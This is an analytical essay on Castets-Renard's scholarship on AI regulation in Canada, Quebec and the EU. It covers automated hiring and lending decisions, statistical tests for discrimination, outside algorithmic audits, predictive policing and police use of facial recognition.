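Under Law 25, much depends on what the recruiter did. Nobody opened this candidate's CV, so she has a good argument that software alone rejected her. If the recruiter had glanced at all 400 CVs alongside their scores, the retailer could say that a person had decided, even if the recruiter followed every score. The AI Act and AIDA avoid this problem because their duties apply to the use of AI in recruitment, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

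She might also learn from an explanation that the career break lowered her score, but not that the tool puts women at a disadvantage. Law 25 does not require anyone to test for that. Quebec's human rights charter forbids discrimination in hiring, but like the woman refused a loan, she would have little evidence for a complaint.

The example supports Castets-Renard's view that federal and provincial governments need to work together. AIDA could have required the Ontario vendor to test its tool, because the sale crossed a provincial border. Quebec can regulate how the Montreal retailer treats its applicants. If either government acts alone, its rules cover only one of the two companies.

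### How far the Brussels effect reaches

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to regulate the global market by itself. Castets-Renard thinks the phrase has become so popular that it means little more than that the EU usually legislates first on digital matters. AIDA borrowed some European ideas, but she pointed out that it was far shorter and simpler than the 250-page AI Act. She said the effect was limited in Canada because a federation divides powers differently and because Canada wants to stay close to the United States, where President Biden's 2023 order on AI put more weight on security.

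Champagne's amendments to Canada's AI bill followed the EU model in several places, such as by requiring companies to write down who is responsible for managing risk, but the bill still failed. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, so aligning with Washington now takes Canada even further from the European model.

However, she says little about how EU rules can also spread through companies. An Ontario vendor that wants customers in Lyon will have to meet the AI Act whatever Canada's Parliament does, and may find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere. Scassa told MPs that the federal government was exploring how standards and certification could help Canadian businesses meet the Act's requirements.

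In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota argue that Canada's market is too small for foreign companies to change their products to suit it, and that another set of rules would burden its own technology firms, 85% of which have fewer than ten employees. They would rather Canada arrange for conformity assessments done in one country to count in others, and keep domestic rules for matters such as banking, Indigenous data and the French language.

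Mutual recognition would save exporters money, and it could have been part of AIDA. But it would not cover a vendor that sells only in Canada and has no foreign assessment to recognise. Its proponents also call the AI Act "fully in force", although its main high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. For now, Canada has no completed European process to rely on for recruitment software.

### Canadian policy after AIDA

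AIDA lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished bills. Scassa told MPs in 2026 that the government seemed clearly unwilling to revive it. She said that privacy law, human rights law and guidance from many regulators already apply to AI in Canada, contrary to the common belief that the country has no AI regulation. But much of the guidance is voluntary and hard to find. She proposed a national body to coordinate the guidance and hear complaints from the public.

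On 4 June 2026 the government launched a strategy called "AI for All", built around trust, opportunity and sovereign control. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034, and doubles the budget of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. At a hearing on 15 June, the Bloc Québécois MP Gabriel Ste-Marie asked the AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether he would introduce a bill like AIDA (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026)). Solomon did not promise one. He talked about the strategy's jobs and investments and pointed to two narrower bills. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, restricts social media for children and covers AI chatbots. Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for businesses.

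Bill C-36 comes closest to AIDA's subject. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, it would give people rights when an automated system makes a prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. They could ask for an explanation and put their case to an employee able to review it. Unlike Law 25, the bill would therefore cover software that only advises a human. Companies that broke the rules could face administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

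Solomon told the committee that the bill would bring transparency when an algorithm makes a decision "about your mortgage or your job". That promise is too broad for jobs. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) explains that the bill covers employees and applicants only at federal works, undertakings or businesses. It would therefore require a bank, but not the Montreal retailer, to explain its CV-screening tool.

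Castets-Renard's 2023 and 2024 texts predate both bills. Bill C-36 relies too much on individuals by the standard of her 2024 argument. It requires privacy assessments in some situations, but its main protection for someone facing an automated decision is a right to ask questions about that decision. It imposes no general duty to test AI for discrimination before sale.

Bill C-36 has also revived the old dispute about the minister's double role. It would move oversight of business privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, who answers to Parliament, to a new five-member commission chosen by cabinet. OpenMedia's campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* objects that the commission would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investors. Gowling WLG describes the commission as independent, and the commission could itself order a company to comply with the law, a power that the amended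 AIDA left to the minister. But the bill would require the commission to consider economic growth and innovation when enforcing privacy law.

Bill C-36 was still waiting for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, when MPs returned in September 2026. Even if it passes, it probably won't take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

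## Testing for discrimination and limiting police surveillance

The duties Castets-Renard wants imposed before software is sold only work if someone can test it for discrimination and recognise a bad result. She worked on that problem in Toulouse with the statisticians Philippe Besse, Aurélien Garivier and Jean-Michel Loubes before she took up her Ottawa chair. In *L'IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique ?* (2018), she and her colleagues examine software that learns from past cases and makes or guides decisions about loans, jobs, medical treatment and release from prison.

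### How software learns to discriminate

Developers build loan software by training it on the records of past customers. The software finds the patterns of income, debts, address and other details that best separate those who repaid from those who did not, and uses them to score new applicants. It can treat women worse than men even if nobody programs it to. If the records contain few women, its predictions for women will be less accurate. If women in the records struggled to repay because employers paid them less, its scores for future applicants will reflect that disadvantage.

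Deleting sex from the records does not solve the problem, because shopping habits or location data can reveal it. It also removes the information a tester needs to find the bias. Besse and colleagues also warn that a prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. A bank that overestimates a customer's risk charges her more interest, which raises her repayments and makes her more likely to default.

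For individual cases, they start from a method that French anti-racism groups already use. A tester sends an employer two CVs that differ only in the name, and French criminal courts accept the result as evidence. With software, the tester can run a set of applicants through it, swap each applicant's sex, and run it again. If someone's result changes, sex made the difference. But this test won't detect discrimination if the software never receives the applicant's sex and uses her shopping habits instead, so the tester then has to compare groups.

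### Disparate impact

American lawyers have compared groups since the 1970s with a measure called disparate impact. It is the rate at which the protected group receives a favourable decision, divided by the rate for the other group:

DI = P(Y = 1 | S = 0) / P(Y = 1 | S = 1)

Y = 1 means a favourable decision, S = 0 means the protected group, and S = 1 means everyone else. Under the US four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination, although an employer can defend its criteria as necessary for the business. The English version of the article, *Can Everyday AI be Ethical?* by Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues, mistakenly prints "above 0.8".

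The rule comes from employment cases, but the arithmetic is the same for loans. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 700 |
| Approved, and would repay | 420 | 560 |
| Approved, but would default | 100 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 52% | 60% |
| Share of good customers refused | 40% | 20% |

The ratio is 52 ÷ 60, or about 0.87, so the software passes. If it had approved only 45% of the women, the ratio would have been 0.75 and it would have failed.

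Yet the software refuses 40% of the women who would have repaid, compared with 20% of the men who would have. The ratio does not show this because the software also approves more women who will default, and these errors partly cancel out in the approval rate. A woman with sound finances gains nothing when the bank lends to other women who cannot repay. A real bank would also have trouble filling in the table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

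Besse and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. The 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.94 with 1,000 applicants of each sex, but from about 0.68 to 1.11 with 100 of each and the same approval rates. A small lender therefore could not tell whether its software had a problem.

The American dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was also about unequal errors. Its maker, Northpointe, said its overall error rate was similar for Black and white defendants, at 30 to 40%. The news site ProPublica followed people after their release and found that, among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had given high scores to Black people much more often than to white people. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, whose work the article cites, showed how both could be right. If one group has a higher recorded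 rate of reoffending, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both groups will make unequal mistakes about them.

Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality the law requires. French law has defined indirect discrimination since 2008 but doesn't set a statistical measure for proving it. In the United States, where disparate impact has the longest legal history, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

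Besse and colleagues propose several controls. Developers can alter the training data or the learning method so that scores depend less on sex, though this makes the scores less accurate. Companies could publish their software's error rate, as French pollsters must publish a margin of error. Independent auditors could award a label to companies that use data fairly. Besse and colleagues also adopt a proposal from a report commissioned by the French government for a discrimination impact assessment, modelled on the assessments that data protection law already requires.

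But in 2018 the four of them thought it was too early for detailed legislation, except perhaps a duty to publish error rates, because the research was only two or three years old. Castets-Renard later suspected the motives of people who held this view, but her own position in 2018 shows that people can hold it in good faith.

### Auditing from the outside

Besse later analyzed a credit-scoring example in *Anticiper les Risques Juridiques des Systèmes d'IA* (2021). He concluded that auditing such software after the fact is difficult or even impossible, so its makers must document it fully beforehand. This supports Castets-Renard's case for imposing duties in advance, but it means everyone else has to rely on the company's own documentation.

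An outsider who distrusts the file can only use the software as a customer would and study its outputs. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) explains what such an audit can prove. Ronan Pons was one of the chair's doctoral candidates, and his co-authors are computer scientists.

They call the simpler kind of audit a "Bobby", after the police officer on the beat, because it checks a precise rule. If a travel site says it sorts flights by price, one flight listed above a cheaper one proves the claim false. A "Sherlock" audit is for cases without a precise rule. The auditor collects many answers, uses them to build a copy of the hidden software, and studies the copy.

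Both have technical limits. An auditor who sends 1,000 applications to a lender and finds no breach can conclude only that breaches are probably rare among similar applications. A Sherlock auditor's conclusions apply to the copy, which may differ from the original. A company that recognises the auditor can make its system behave better for her than for its customers, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less during emissions tests.

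The auditor bears the legal risks, which Le Merrer and colleagues describe mainly for French civil cases. Many websites forbid automated queries. Testing recruitment software with real people's CVs may break data protection law, and French law punishes unlawful collection of personal data with up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Invented CVs avoid that risk, but a judge may give the results less weight. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, so it does not cover most independent researchers.

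A French civil judge can also exclude evidence that the auditor obtained unlawfully, unless it was necessary and proportionate. France's highest civil court confirmed in December 2023 that judges may admit unfairly obtained evidence on those conditions. This helps a refused applicant who has no other way to prove her case, but she learns whether the judge accepts the evidence only after taking the risk. A statutory right for accredited researchers to test high-risk systems would be more useful. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers study data from the largest online platforms, but it doesn't cover a bank's loan software.

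### Impact assessments for predictive policing

In *Human Rights and Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Predictive Policing* (2021), Castets-Renard examines software that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. She lists New York, Chicago and Los Angeles as cities that use such software, although the Los Angeles police had stopped using PredPol, one of her main examples, in April 2020.

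Police records show where officers found crime, which is not always where most of it happened. Suppose drug use is equally common in two neighbourhoods but police patrol one twice as much. They will record more offences there, the software will forecast more, and the force will send still more patrols. Checking the forecasts against later arrests would make the software look accurate.

Castets-Renard thinks these systems threaten fundamental rights and the guarantees of criminal procedure. She wants ethical standards to reinforce constitutional rights, and she sees an algorithmic impact assessment as a practical way to reduce the risks. In the example, an assessor would ask before the launch whether the data measured crime or police patrols, how many more people officers would stop in the first neighbourhood, and whether the force could use victims' reports instead.

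Like other duties that apply before harm occurs, the assessment would not require a resident to prove that software had sent the officer who stopped him. But police who assess their own system have an interest in approving it, so someone else must be able to refuse approval. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions does not solve this problem because it excludes criminal matters.

### Facial recognition in Quebec and Canada

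*Cadre juridique applicable à l'utilisation de la reconnaissance faciale* (2020), a report on facial recognition co-funded by Castets-Renard's chair and OBVIA, already discusses an outside body with the power to refuse. In it, Castets-Renard, Guiraud and Avril-Gagnon compare the rules for police in Quebec and the rest of Canada with those in Europe and the United States, to find solutions Quebec could adopt. They compare legal texts more than results, partly because many of the American rules were only a year or two old.

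Facial recognition software turns a photograph into a set of measurements, such as the distance between the eyes. A phone compares its owner's face with one stored set, while police usually compare an unknown face with thousands. The software then returns those similar enough to pass a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people police want but also produces more false matches.

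Even a small error rate can produce many false alerts in a crowd. Suppose police scan 50,000 people at a stadium for ten suspects, and the software finds nine of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in every thousand. Officers will get about 59 alerts, and about 50 will be wrong. Castets-Renard and colleagues therefore want a human to check matches, and they warn police not to expect savings on staff.

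Two cases made the subject urgent in Canada. The American company Clearview AI had copied billions of photographs from social networks and other websites without consent, and let police search them with a picture of a suspect. The RCMP and police in Toronto, Vancouver, Calgary, Edmonton and Halifax had used the service, in some cities only once or twice. The public learned of this largely from journalists. In July 2020, Clearview told Canada's privacy commissioners that it would stop offering its service in Canada.

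The other case was an open purchase by the Sûreté du Québec, the provincial police, which signed a $4.4 million contract in June 2020 with the French company Idemia, the only bidder. The force wanted to compare images of suspects with tens of thousands of mugshots. It already held the mugshots lawfully, so the objections to Clearview's database did not apply, but no law specified which crimes justified a search or how close a match had to be.

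Castets-Renard and colleagues conclude that Canadian and Quebec law was inadequate. Privacy statutes treated a face image as personal information but gave it no special protection, and no statute specifically regulated police facial recognition. Privacy law also cannot deal with every harm. For example, people may stay away from a demonstration if they expect police to identify them.

General privacy law still offered some protection, as one of their own examples shows. After the 2011 Stanley Cup riot in Vancouver, British Columbia's public car insurer offered to search its driving-licence photographs for rioters. The province's privacy commissioner ruled that the insurer could not do so for the police without a warrant, subpoena or court order, because drivers had supplied the photographs for another purpose.

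### American "bans"

Castets-Renard and colleagues concluded that most of the American city ordinances reported in the press as bans on facial recognition regulate it instead. Santa Clara County requires its elected board to approve surveillance technology and a policy for using it. New York City requires its police to disclose what surveillance technology they use but does little to restrict how they use it. Boston's ordinance bars the city from using facial recognition, but its police may use some evidence from someone else's system if they did not request the search.

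They are right that a headline about a "ban" can leave out large exceptions, but they overstate the point. Boston's police cannot run their own facial recognition system, which is what most people would understand by a ban. San Francisco requires approval for other surveillance tools but prohibits its departments from using facial recognition, with narrow exceptions. These cities show that a legislature can prohibit its own police from using the technology and still decide how to treat evidence from elsewhere.

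### Conditions or an immediate ban

The 2020 report ends with three recommendations:

1. Decide publicly which police uses bring enough security to justify the loss of freedom.
2. Strengthen privacy law, especially for biometric data, and make privacy assessments cover other fundamental rights.
3. If police are to use facial recognition, pass a restrictive law that makes their use public and gives an independent commission the power to authorise it, supervise it and impose significant penalties.

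Castets-Renard and her co-authors argue that privacy is not an absolute right, that facial recognition has undeniable security benefits, and that legislation is the best way to balance the two. They offer little evidence of these benefits. At a webinar about the report, Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, doubted claims that the technology is valuable for finding missing children, because nobody had backed them with systematic analysis (Biometric Update's *Facial recognition critics consider the options in OBVIA webinar*).

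Two months earlier, 31 organisations and 46 individuals had asked the federal government to immediately ban the use of facial recognition by the RCMP, other federal police and the intelligence agencies. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) organised the appeal with OpenMedia, and its *Open Letter* called the technology invasive, inaccurate and unregulated. The signatories also objected to racial bias. *Canadian Government Must Ban Use of Facial Recognition Surveillance*, a statement from British Columbia's civil liberties association (BCCLA), said that leading systems misidentified Black, Asian and Indigenous faces 10 to 100 times more often. OpenMedia's *Over 75 civil society organizations and experts call for immediate ban* (2020) added that Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had stopped supplying police for a year, while the RCMP was still using Clearview.

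The signatories wanted a public consultation and clear laws as well as a ban, so the two positions are closer than they might seem. They differ over what police may do before a new law passes. The signatories would stop police from using the technology immediately, whereas Castets-Renard and her co-authors set conditions for a future law without calling for a moratorium in the meantime. The signatories had the better argument on this point. If the existing law is inadequate and the risks to freedom are considerable, police should not keep using the technology while legislators decide.

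Inaccuracy is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because developers can reduce errors and a system that recognised everyone perfectly would be a more powerful tool for following people. Biometric Update reported that by 2023 campaigners were relying more on the argument about surveillance.

### What has changed since 2020

Quebec's Law 25 now treats biometric information as sensitive. Since September 2022, an organisation creating a biometric database has had to tell the province's privacy regulator at least 60 days before using it. The regulator can prohibit the database or order its destruction. This is part of what the 2020 report recommended, but the organisation only has to give notice and can go ahead unless the regulator intervenes. Law 25 also lets a public body reuse personal information without consent when necessary to apply a Quebec law, even if that law doesn't mention the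 use. Castets-Renard and colleagues had warned that this exception could allow police to search photographs taken for identity documents.

The EU has gone further with the AI Act, which now bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country that wants these exceptions must pass its own law. Police then need an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or an independent authority. These rules are close to the conditional model in the 2020 report.

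The Act bans untargeted scraping, which is how Clearview built its database. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser and, like the other high-risk duties, do not apply yet. The Act also bans predicting that an individual will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. That ban does not cover software that forecasts crime by neighbourhood, so the problem of uneven patrols remains.

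Canadian privacy commissioners found in 2021 that Clearview and the RCMP had broken the law, and they issued guidance for police the following year. A parliamentary committee recommended a moratorium. The government replied in February 2023 that it was reviewing privacy law and was open to a new framework. Civil-liberties groups called this reply inadequate, according to Biometric Update. AIDA would have put some duties on companies that sell AI to police, and Bill C-36 could bind a supplier such as Clearview, but neither bill covers the RCMP.

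Meanwhile, in 2024, the York and Peel regional police forces, near Toronto, announced a shared Idemia system for comparing images from investigations with mugshots. Ontario's privacy commissioner had published guidelines on such systems that January, but they do not give her the power to block one.

In December 2025, Edmonton's police began a trial of body cameras that compare the faces of people near an officer with a watch list of about 7,000 people. California had prohibited facial recognition on police body cameras for three years, until its law expired in 2023. The Edmonton force sent its privacy assessment to Alberta's commissioner on the day it announced the trial. A commission like the one Castets-Renard and her co-authors proposed would have required the force to wait for an answer before starting the trial.
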